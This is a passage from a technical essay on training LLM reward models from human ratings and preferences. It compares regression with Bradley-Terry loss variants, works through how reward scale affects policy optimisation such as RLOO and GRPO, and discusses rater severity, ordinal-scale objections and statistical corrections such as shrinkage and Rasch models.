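| Current margin | Plain Bradley-Terry | Margin Bradley-Terry | Scaled Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

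Margin Bradley-Terry keeps widening the gap between the two responses' rewards long after the reward model ranks them correctly, while scaled Bradley-Terry applies most of its extra gradient to pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

Wang and colleagues argue for the scaled loss by comparing loss values. At a current margin of 1 and a strength of 3, the margin loss is 2.13 although the order is correct, and they worry that a loss this high could lead the model away from correct predictions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the gradient of the margin loss still pushes that pair's rewards further apart in the right direction, about as strongly as the scaled loss does. Widening the pair's margin could do harm only if it changed the weights that all responses share in a way that upset the order of another pair.

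They also expect scaled Bradley-Terry to cope better with annotation errors, because mistakes are more common among slight preferences, which have less weight. That seems reasonable for mistakes about close pairs. But if an annotator clicks the wrong side and records a strong preference backwards, scaling triples the weight of that error in the loss.

#### The Linux example again

Suppose a developer enters each annotator's choice as a separate label and uses the rating gap as $m$. The Linux users pick A with $m = 2$, and the others pick B with $m = 1$.

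In scaled Bradley-Terry, A's total weight is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ and B's is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The best margin is therefore $\log(0.8/0.6)$, about +0.29, which ranks A above B again. Scaled Bradley-Terry and regression agree on the order in general. Let $G_A$ be the sum of all the rating gaps in favour of A, divided by the number of annotators, and $G_B$ the same for B. The regression margin is $G_A - G_B$ and the scaled Bradley-Terry margin is $\log(G_A/G_B)$, so both are positive exactly when $G_A$ is larger. Doubling every rating gap doubles the regression margin but leaves the scaled one unchanged. When annotators are unanimous, the scaled loss still has no finite optimum.

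Margin Bradley-Terry has its optimum where the pushes from the two groups balance:

$$0.4\,\sigma(2-d) = 0.6\,\sigma(1+d).$$

The solution is about −0.52, which favours B even more than the plain loss does. Including preference strength has moved the margin further from the regression answer, even though the Linux users, who prefer A, feel more strongly. This is because the gradient from each label can't exceed 1 in magnitude. The Linux users' labels already had fairly large gradients at the plain optimum, so raising their $m$ increases those gradients proportionally less than raising the other group's does. Even if the Linux users' preference were infinitely strong, the best margin would only rise to −0.31.

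Under the margin loss, reward margins also no longer correspond to choice probabilities. Suppose that, for a different pair, 60 per cent of annotators pick A and the rest pick B. The plain loss is minimised at a margin of 0.405. The margin loss is minimised at 0.73 if everyone's preference is slight ($m = 1$) and at 2.32 if everyone's preference is strong ($m = 3$). In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 2.32 would mean that 91 per cent pick A. Scaled Bradley-Terry gives 0.405 in both cases, because equal weights cancel.

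These results depend on keeping the individual labels, whereas NVIDIA used the rounded average of the three closest preference scores. With five annotators, two of them Linux users, the scores would be 2, 2, −1, −1 and −1, counting preferences for A as positive. The three closest are all −1, so the training set would record a slight preference for B and omit the disagreement. Averaging all five gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA excluded pairs with a score of 0. Filtering ratings the same way would also reverse the regression result, since the three closest ratings of A are all 2. How a developer combines annotators' labels can therefore matter as much here as the choice of loss.

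#### Does the extra term help?

*Llama 2* reports that the margin term improved accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better, and that larger values of $m$ improved it further. The term also pushed rewards towards two extremes, with fewer in between, and this split grew with $m$. The table of pushes shows why this is expected. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts $m$ according to the reward model's own confidence, to avoid collecting preference strengths from people, and reports gains in reward accuracy and on downstream tasks. However, such a margin could reinforce the model's mistakes when it is confident but wrong.

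Adding a margin term to the pairwise loss has not become standard. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale. On NVIDIA's data, reward models trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss scored higher on RewardBench than those trained with the plain or margin versions.

### Score ranges in trained models

The two methods can produce rewards on very different scales. Wang and colleagues report that their regression models typically produce scores between 0 and 4, the same range as the ratings in HelpSteer2, while their best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.65.

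That range of 36 points reflects more than Bradley-Terry training. The team started from a regression model that predicted helpfulness, trained it further with the scaled loss, and then extrapolated the change in its weights by a factor of 1.52, moving them further in the same direction. Extrapolation may well have stretched the rewards too. The range also covers many prompts, each with its own offset, so it doesn't measure the margin between any two responses to one prompt. If two responses to the same prompt did differ by 36, interpreting that margin as log-odds would imply odds of several quadrillion to one, which about 7,000 pairs of responses could never support.

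A single reward from this model is a poor guide to a response's quality. Wang and colleagues found that a RewardBench response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. The mismatch in units also caused trouble when they reversed the training stages, starting a regression model from a Bradley-Terry model. A response with a reward of −15 and a rating of 3 begins with a squared error of 324. They suspect that errors this large made the Bradley-Terry model a worse starting point than a randomly initialised output layer.

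*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a bounded alternative. Its reward model outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and the probability that people prefer A is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. In the Linux example, such a model could give A a 40 per cent chance of a 5 and a 60 per cent chance of a 2, and give B a 100 per cent chance of a 3. A developer could then calculate both the mean gap of 0.2 and A's 40 per cent vote share.

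However, choices alone would not teach the model that distribution, because any pair of distributions in which A beats B 40 per cent of the time fits the votes equally well. The paper's gradient analysis shows that training moves the chosen response's probability towards the top of the scale and the rejected response's towards the bottom. If everyone picks a response they would rate 4 over one they would rate 3, the model still tends towards rating them at opposite ends of the scale. The scale limits how large the margin can get but doesn't make it correct. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to some responses to tie the ratings to absolute quality.

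### Scale and offset in policy training

Scale and offset make no difference to best of $n$, but in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty the size of the margins matters. The policy that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Comparing two responses gives

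$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_A\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_B\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_B\mid x)} + \frac{r_\theta(x,y_A)-r_\theta(x,y_B)}{\beta}.$$

Ideal training thus shifts the log-odds of writing A rather than B by the margin divided by $\beta$. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels, because it adds the same amount to both rewards.

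Suppose the starting model writes only the two programs from the Linux example, each half the time. The table shows how often it writes program A after ideal training with each reward model.

| Reward model's loss | Margin of A over B | Share of A, $\beta=1$ | Share of A, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −0.405 | 40% | 1.7% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 0.29 | 57% | 95% |
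| Margin Bradley-Terry | −0.52 | 37% | 0.5% |

With $\beta = 1$ and a plain Bradley-Terry reward, the policy produces A exactly as often as annotators picked it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same 60–40 vote, it almost never produces A. Real training runs stop well before they reach the ideal policy, but the table shows why a value of $\beta$ tuned for one reward model is a poor guide for another. Developers usually choose $\beta$ by trying a range of values. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 for one of their algorithms.

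Tuning $\beta$ corrects for a difference in scale only if it is the same on every prompt. If the judgement noise $s$ varies from prompt to prompt, dividing a Bradley-Terry margin by $\beta$ gives the quality gap divided by $\beta s$, so the effective penalty is heavier where people judge less consistently. This makes the policy cautious on contested questions, which many developers would want. But it also makes the policy change more for small, obvious differences, such as a misspelt heading, than for large differences that are hard to see. With regression margins, a one-point gap counts the same on every prompt.

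#### Offsets and noise

The offset also cancels from the average update when developers train a policy with policy gradient, the usual method. Each step makes a sampled response more or less probable in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change the average update.

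A single training step uses only a few responses, so a per-prompt offset can add a lot of noise. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model adds 10 to all rewards on one prompt and subtracts 10 on another, and the developer uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Any response sampled for the first prompt then gets an advantage of about +10, even if it is the worst of the likely responses and the real margins between them are around 1. The noise would average out over many samples, but slowly.

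REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) removes any offset shared by all the rewards for a prompt. It samples several responses to the prompt and subtracts a baseline from each one's reward, equal to the average reward of the others. Rewards of 3, 4 and 5 become −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and so do rewards of 13, 14 and 15. RLOO keeps the scale of the rewards, so doubling them doubles the results.

#### Margins that are too small

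Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the size of the margins affects the speed of policy training. They measure it by the variance of the rewards for responses that the policy is likely to write, which is half the average squared margin between two such responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r-r')^2\right].$$

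Multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Halving every margin cuts the variance to a quarter, so this minimum time grows by about 60 per cent. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. Training could be very slow even with a model that ranked every response correctly, if it gave nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy was likely to write.

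A uniform change of scale is the easiest to fix, because developers can normalise the rewards and adjust $\beta$ to match. Common optimisers such as Adam also divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. Normalising helps less when the large margins are between responses that the policy never generates.

To test this, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale. They used the regression model ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on pairwise preferences derived from its scores. They also made a version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but smaller margins. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each reward model.

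The squeezed version had a variance of 0.11 and, by construction, perfect accuracy. The five Bradley-Terry models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses. Even so, the policy's true reward rose significantly faster with less accurate models than with the squeezed one. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward. These correlations come from a few reward models, including one the team built to make the point, so their exact values mean little.

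ArmoRM's variance was 0.26, lower than that of any Bradley-Terry model trained on its labels. In the first couple of passes, training the policy with one of those models raised its ArmoRM score faster than training with ArmoRM directly. These results fit the analysis of unanimous choices, since a fixed scoring model always labels a given pair the same way and Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the margin. But the experiment did not compare the two training methods on matched human data, and some of the Bradley-Terry models were also trained on the policy's own responses.

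When ratings crowd near the top of the scale, regression may leave only small margins between good responses. If two good responses have mean ratings of 4.8 and 5, the regression margin is only 0.2 rating points, but the Bradley-Terry margin is 1.4 in log-odds if 80 per cent of people pick the better one. Much of the regression model's range would cover bad responses that a good policy no longer writes.

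Large margins do not help if the reward model scores the worse response higher. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the largest reward variance for every policy but scored only 65.4 on RewardBench. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but not the largest rise in the true reward. In the earlier experiment, too, the true reward levelled off sooner with the Bradley-Terry models than with ArmoRM, and could fall if training went on long enough.

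#### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, removes the rewards' scale as well as their offset. It samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Predicted ratings of 4.79, 4.80 and 4.81 therefore produce the same updates as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. Standard GRPO applies the drift penalty separately from the normalized reward, so rescaling the rewards does not change their weight relative to the penalty either.

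This division solves the problem of small margins on a given prompt, but it also amplifies differences that may be only noise in the reward model. Lambert describes the resulting bias towards prompts whose rewards vary little. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its updates equal RLOO's up to a constant factor and again depend on the scale of the rewards.

When a group has two responses, the division preserves only their order. In the Linux example, a regression reward model's scores after the division are +1 for A and −1 for B, although its original margin is only a fifth of a rating point. A plain Bradley-Terry model gives the opposite scores.

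## What averaging ratings assumes about the scale and the raters

A one-point gap between two rewards predicted by a regression-trained model has a definite meaning only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and for every rater. Averaging ratings therefore assumes three things. First, the steps are equal, so moving from 1 to 2 takes as much improvement as moving from 4 to 5. Second, raters share a zero and a unit, so one person's 3 stands for the same quality as another's, and a two-point gap stands for the same difference. Third, each rater uses the scale the same way for different tasks, such as a recipe and a contract, and throughout a project.

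These assumptions can fail separately. The members of a panel could agree on every rating but all treat the step from 4 to 5 as twice as large as the others. Or they could all use even steps, but one member could rate every response a point lower than the rest do.

### A model of one rating

Let $q_i$ be the quality of response $i$, in points on the one-to-five scale. A simple model of the rating from rater $j$ is

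$$s_{ij} = \operatorname{round}\left(a_j + b_j q_i + \varepsilon_{ij}\right),$$

where results below 1 become 1 and results above 5 become 5. The shift $a_j$ is the rater's severity, and it is negative for a strict rater. The stretch $b_j$ says how much of the scale the rater uses, so someone with $b_j = 0.5$ turns a two-point difference in quality into one point. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is noise such as slips and passing moods.

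In this example, response A has quality 4 and response B has quality 3. A severe rater has a shift of −1 and a lenient rater has a shift of +1. Both raters have a stretch of 1 and make no random errors.

| | Severe rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| A (quality 4) | 3 | 5 |
| B (quality 3) | 2 | 4 |

If the severe rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the dataset contains a 3 for A and a 4 for B. Regression then ranks B above A, even though either rater would choose A if shown both responses.

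The problem disappears when the same people rate both responses, as they did for HelpSteer2, but filtering can bring it back. If five people rate two responses and a developer follows NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest ratings of each, the ratings kept for one response may come from different people than those kept for the other.

| | Five ratings, in the same order of raters | Mean of all five | Mean of the three closest |
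|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 2.33 |
| B | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 2.6 | 3.67 |

Four raters prefer A by a point, and the fifth rates the two equally. The filter keeps the strict raters' scores for A and the lenient raters' scores for B, so B ends up rated above A. Scale AI removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest, so splits this wide should have been uncommon in HelpSteer2, but the filter doesn't guard against them.

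### When severity is noise and when it is bias

If every rater has a stretch of 1 and rounding is negligible, the mean rating that regression learns is

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid x,y] = q(x,y) + \mathbb{E}[a_j \mid x,y].$$

The second term is the average severity of the people who rate responses like this one. When developers assign raters at random, this term adds the same constant to every reward and changes no comparison, so severity only makes the labels noisier. If rater severity has a standard deviation of half a point and a separate group of three people rates each response, severity alone would reverse a true gap of half a point about one time in nine. With a single rater per response, that rises to about one time in four. A network trained on many similar responses averages out much of this noise.

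Random assignment doesn't settle whose scale the reward model learns. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate reward models to individual raters, points out that pooled data produce a reward model of the average rater, who may not match any actual annotator. This does little harm to the ranking if raters differ only in how they shift and stretch the scale, but it matters more if they disagree about what makes a response good.

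Rater severity biases the reward model when it correlates with something the model can detect in the text. Suppose only lawyers rate legal answers, and they are half a point stricter than everyone else. The reward model will learn to score legal answers half a point lower, and more data of the same kind will only make it learn that gap more precisely. The ranking of two answers to the same legal question won't change, but selecting answers by score across prompts would discard too many legal ones. The same can happen when a different team rates each language.

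Differences in strictness between raters do more damage when the choice of rater depends on which model wrote the response. If a strict team rated everything from an older language model and a lenient team rated everything from a newer one, the network could learn to give lower scores to responses in the older model's style. That would distort comparisons between responses to the same prompt too.

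Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a bias of this kind in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on users' reactions in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that users often complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. A language model checked the complaints and identified about 572 as unjustified, in a dataset of 186,000 labels. Without this correction, the accuracy of their four-billion-parameter model on pairs where refusal was the better response fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent, far below chance. These users were strict specifically about refusals, so averaging over more of them would not have helped.

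Changes in strictness over time have the same effect. If annotators grow stricter during a project and the coding prompts come last, the reward model will learn to score code lower. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises standard statistical models of raters for usually treating a person's severity as constant across items and independent of the order in which they are rated. Shuffling the queue turns most of this drift into noise. Using one language model as the only rater removes differences between people but does not guarantee stable ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) includes instability between model versions in its audit of automatic essay scoring.

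### The ordinal objection

Even identical raters with no drift might not use equal steps between ratings. Stevens (1946) made the classic form of this objection in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He distinguished an ordinal scale, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning, from an interval scale, on which equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured. He considered a statistic suitable for a scale only if it remains valid after every relabelling the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. The median passes this test because the same item stays in the middle, but the mean fails.

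Suppose everyone rates response A 3, while half the raters give response B a 2 and the other half give it a 5. The means are 3 and 3.5, so B ranks higher. Now suppose the five labels stand for qualities of 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, with the largest gap between labels 2 and 3. A then averages 4 and B averages 3.5, so A ranks higher. We can't tell from the ratings alone which spacing is right.

Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He wrote that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he granted them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often give useful results. He thought banning them would probably serve no good purpose.

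Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averaging ordinal ratings as if they were on an interval scale can reverse the order of two groups. In their preferred model, each rating comes from an opinion on a hidden continuous scale, which thresholds divide into categories. The mean rating depends on the spread of the opinions as well as on their average, so the group with the higher mean rating can have the lower average opinion. They also surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article that mentioned Likert scales and analysed ordinal data had treated the data as interval measurements.

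A reversal can happen even with equally spaced thresholds, such as 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, if opinions follow a normal distribution that can extend past 5.

| Response | Average opinion | Spread (standard deviation) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| D | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.57 |

People have a higher opinion of C on average, but D gets the higher mean rating. Enthusiasts who would give C a 7 can only give it a 5, while its critics can express their full dislike. Adding raters only brings the sample means closer to 4.23 for C and 4.57 for D. Liddell and Kruschke likewise found that averaging several ordinal measurements did not solve the problem.

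Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, applied the objection to the common practice of ranking text generators by average rating. In a survey they cite, 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one gave a reason. They also proved that rounding can reverse a ranking even when the steps are equal. Suppose raters round up to the next whole number. System X always writes texts worth 3.0, and system Y writes texts worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half. X is better, at 3.0 against 2.6, but its average rating is 3 and Y's is 3.5.

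Such a reversal is possible only if the true averages are less than a step apart, which is common when researchers compare a new system with a slightly older one. Reversals should be rarer when many raters score the same response. If their opinions spread over a full step or more, the average rounding error is roughly the same for every response, except near the ends of the scale, so it cancels when responses are compared.

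The two researchers also tested averaging on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of four sizes. They expected to find five preferences, mainly for larger models over smaller ones. Average ratings on a five-point scale recovered two of them. When annotators instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system to another, their estimates recovered all five. The expected preferences came from assumptions about model size and from earlier studies, so the result is evidence of a problem with ratings but doesn't measure how often they mislead.

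### How much of the objection survives

Defenders of averages usually argue that the statistical methods are robust. Norman, in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, defended methods such as regression and analysis of variance against reviewers who reject them because Likert data are ordinal. The average of a large sample of ratings follows a nearly normal distribution however the individual ratings are distributed, so a test for a difference between two average ratings works well. But this does not answer Liddell and Kruschke, because the dispute is over whether the average rating stands for quality. With C and D, a larger sample would only strengthen the evidence that D has the higher average rating, which is true.

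Other critics reject Stevens's list of permitted statistics altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his scale types to choose an analysis, and *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) recommends checking whether a method's statistical assumptions are plausible. A reward model trained with squared error can estimate the mean of the recorded ratings even if the steps between points on the scale are unequal. A developer assumes equal steps when treating those means, or the gaps between them, as amounts of quality.

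The order of responses is safer than the gaps. The mean rating on a five-point scale equals

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = 1 + P(s>1) + P(s>2) + P(s>3) + P(s>4).$$

If opinions of two responses have the same spread and differ only in their average, the better response is more likely to exceed every rating threshold, so its mean rating is higher however unequal the steps are. This holds even if raters have different thresholds, as long as developers assign raters to responses at random. Unequal steps then distort only the margins between mean ratings, which affects policy training but not best-of-$n$ selection, since that depends only on the order. The order can be wrong when the spreads differ, as with C and D.

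*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) challenged the common belief that only a rater's ranking is useful when nobody knows how that rater uses the scale. In its basic case, two items are randomly assigned to two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one. Each reviewer can distort the scale in any way that keeps better items above worse ones. Since neither reviewer has compared the items, rankings provide no information, and a ranking method can only guess.

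They proved that no fixed rule for turning the scores into a decision always beats guessing, but a randomised rule does. It picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, for instance

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right) \quad\text{for a gap } g.$$

The severe and lenient raters show why this works. Half the time, the severe rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B. A gets a 3 and B gets a 4, so the order is wrong and the gap is 1. The other half, the raters are swapped. A gets a 5 and B gets a 2, so the order is right and the gap is 3. Always picking the higher score would be right 50 per cent of the time. The randomised rule picks A with a probability of 25 per cent in the first case and 87.5 per cent in the second, which averages to 56 per cent. Because both raters would score A above B, a gap in the wrong direction is always smaller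 than the gap in the right direction that results from swapping the raters.

The result shows why developers should not turn ratings from different people into choices, though it doesn't justify trusting a single pair of scores. In the example, the average gap over many random assignments is one point in favour of A, which is the true difference. If developers converted each pair of ratings into a choice, A and B would each win half the time. Wang and Shah's analysis assumes that each reviewer's scores match that reviewer's own ranking. They consider this realistic for peer review but not necessarily for hurried crowdwork.

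### When comparisons estimate quality better

Two ratings imply an order, so one could argue that a rating always contains more information than a choice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A hundred people did each task, randomly assigned either to give numbers or to choose between two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into choices and compared their errors with those in the direct choices.

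| Task | Error, direct choices | Error, choices from numbers | Median time, choices | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
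| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct choices had fewer errors in every task, so people evidently do not compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. The advantage was only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for relevance, the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's response. These tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is the share of answers on which people disagreed. Part of the time saved may come from each choice covering two items.

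A choice can be less noisy and still be less useful, because it provides only one bit. To weigh the two, Shah and colleagues assumed that a rating equals quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that a person choosing between two items perceives the difference in quality with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, the best achievable squared error per item in the worst case is

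$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\ \text{for ratings, and between}\quad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{for choices.}$$

The number $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks when the difference between the items is large relative to the noise. Annotators then almost always choose the same item, so their choices give little information about how large the difference is.

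The errors from ratings and choices fall at the same rate as the number of judgements grows, so a large dataset does not by itself favour either format. The outcome depends on how much less noisy choices are, and the theory gives little guidance on that. Even with $\kappa$ at a quarter, the two constants for choices are 0.0002 and 80. The bounds guarantee an advantage for choices only if the noise in ratings is about nine times the noise in choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) extends the analysis but leaves the exact boundary to future work. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each format with a small pilot on items with known answers.

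The formula also assumes that rating errors are independent. A rater's severity shifts all of their ratings in the same direction, so if a strict rater handles many similar responses, collecting more ratings from that person won't average the shift out. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) concludes that, for learning a policy, preferences have no provable advantage over ratings when both are equally biased and uncertain. Their practical success may therefore mean that people's choices are less distorted than their ratings.

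### What pooled choices assume

Choices do remove severity. When one rater compares A and B, the shift cancels:

$$(a_j+b_jq_A)-(a_j+b_jq_B)=b_j(q_A-q_B).$$

The stretch and the noise both remain in pairwise comparisons. In a Bradley-Terry model with individual raters, the probability that rater $j$ picks A is $\sigma(\beta_j(q_A-q_B))$, where $\beta_j$ measures how consistently that person notices a difference in quality. Standard Bradley-Terry training uses the same $\beta$ for every rater.

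Suppose half the annotators are careful, with $\beta_j = 3$, and the other half click at random, with $\beta_j = 0$. For a quality gap of 1, the careful half pick the better response 95 per cent of the time, so 73 per cent of all choices favour it and the ideal margin is 0.98. For a gap of 2, the share is 75 per cent and the margin is 1.09. Doubling the gap barely changes the margin, which stays below $\log 3$, about 1.10, however large the gap is. The margins still rank the responses correctly, but if the careless annotators mostly work on one topic, margins on that topic will be too small.

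Other researchers have let $\beta$ vary with an annotator's expertise or the estimated difficulty of the comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews this work and objects that it adjusts $\beta$ for the situation as a whole, although some biases depend on the particular responses.

Such biases do not cancel. If one annotator likes long answers and another dislikes them, the length of each response affects the comparison. *BA-DPO* (2026) handles this within direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on choices without a separate reward model. It adds a term for a declared attribute, with its own coefficient for each annotator. In reward terms, the log-odds that annotator $j$ picks A become

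$$r_A-r_B+c_j(z_A-z_B),$$

where $z$ is the attribute, for example length. Removing the average of the coefficients $c_j$ removes the shared bias, and the individual deviations describe the annotators. The method requires developers to know which annotator made each choice, and to name the biased attribute in advance. Changes within one person are harder to model, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that shifts in an annotator's state during the work distort preferences and persist in the reward model.

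Choices also discard the strength of a preference, so the majority and the mean can disagree, as in the Linux example. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly argue that a system whose outputs win most comparisons may still be the worse system if its rare failures are catastrophic.

Ties are awkward because a plain Bradley-Terry model always has a winner. If developers drop tied pairs, they lose the evidence that the two responses are close. If they force a choice, the label for an evenly matched pair is a coin toss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) instead allows graded labels $z$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and uses the loss

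$$-z\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-z)\log\left(1-\sigma(r_A-r_B)\right).$$

A tie pulls the two rewards together. The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. If so, graded labels vary less than forced choices with the same average. The paper finds that including some tied pairs improves the reward model with the number of training samples held fixed.

### Correcting for the rater

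The simplest correction for ratings is to standardise each rater's scores using that rater's own mean and standard deviation. If everyone rates a random sample of the same pool, this corrects both for raters who score higher or lower overall and for raters who use more or less of the scale.

Standardising each rater's scores also removes real differences in quality if the raters did not rate comparable responses. Suppose one rater gives weak legal drafts a mean rating of 2, and another gives good recipes a mean of 4. After standardisation, both sets have a mean of zero, and a draft that got a 3 scores higher than a recipe that got a 4. Standardising per rater can therefore erase the between-prompt differences that distinguish regression from Bradley-Terry training. It also doesn't correct unequal steps in a rater's scale, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, because it multiplies every step by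 the same number.

A rater's severity is also hard to estimate from a small sample. With HelpSteer2's standard deviation of 1.27, the mean of ten ratings has a standard error of 0.4 points, which may be as large as the severity that the developer wants to remove. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found the attempt to normalise reviewers' scores there "significantly harmful".

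A safer correction moves each rater only part of the way. For the shift alone, a standard estimate is

$$\hat a_j=\frac{n_j\tau^2}{n_j\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\bar s_j-\bar s),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of ratings from rater $j$, $\bar s_j$ is their mean, $\bar s$ is the overall mean, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of severity between raters, and $\sigma$ is that of one rater's ratings. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.27$, a person with ten ratings gets 61 per cent of the apparent correction, and one with a hundred gets 94 per cent. *PEBS* applies this idea, known as empirical Bayes shrinkage, to reward models, and it adjusts both a shift and a stretch for each annotator.

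Developers can also estimate severity while they train the reward model. The regression loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(a_j+b_j\,r_\theta(x,y)-s_{ij}\right)^2\right],$$

with the shifts forced to average 0 and the stretches to average 1. (Otherwise, adding a point to every shift and subtracting one from every reward would fit equally well.) After training, the developer discards $a_j$ and $b_j$ and uses $r_\theta$. This works only if different raters judge overlapping material. If the lawyers rate all the legal answers and nothing else, no calculation can tell strict lawyers from poor answers. Giving every rater a shared set of responses, drawn from all topics, solves this at the cost of some extra ratings.

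Educational testing has long used a related approach, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it separately to people and to language models that rated summaries, in the form

$$\log\frac{P(s=c+1)}{P(s=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, such as coherence. The threshold $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from category $c$ to the next, and it can differ from step to step. If a rater is one unit stricter, the odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are lower by a factor of 2.7, and the same factor applies at every step.

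Because the model accounts for a rater's severity only by subtracting it, the difference in quality between two summaries does not depend on who rated them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls this invariance the defining commitment of Rasch measurement, which requires the data to fit the model and not the other way round. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale or is strict only about code violates this requirement. A more flexible model can describe such a rater, but it needs more ratings from each rater.

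### Ordinal reward models

Ordinal regression addresses unequal steps by learning where the thresholds lie. A common version adds four numbers $t_1<t_2<t_3<t_4$ to the reward model and sets

$$P(s>k\mid x,y)=\sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y)-t_k\right).$$

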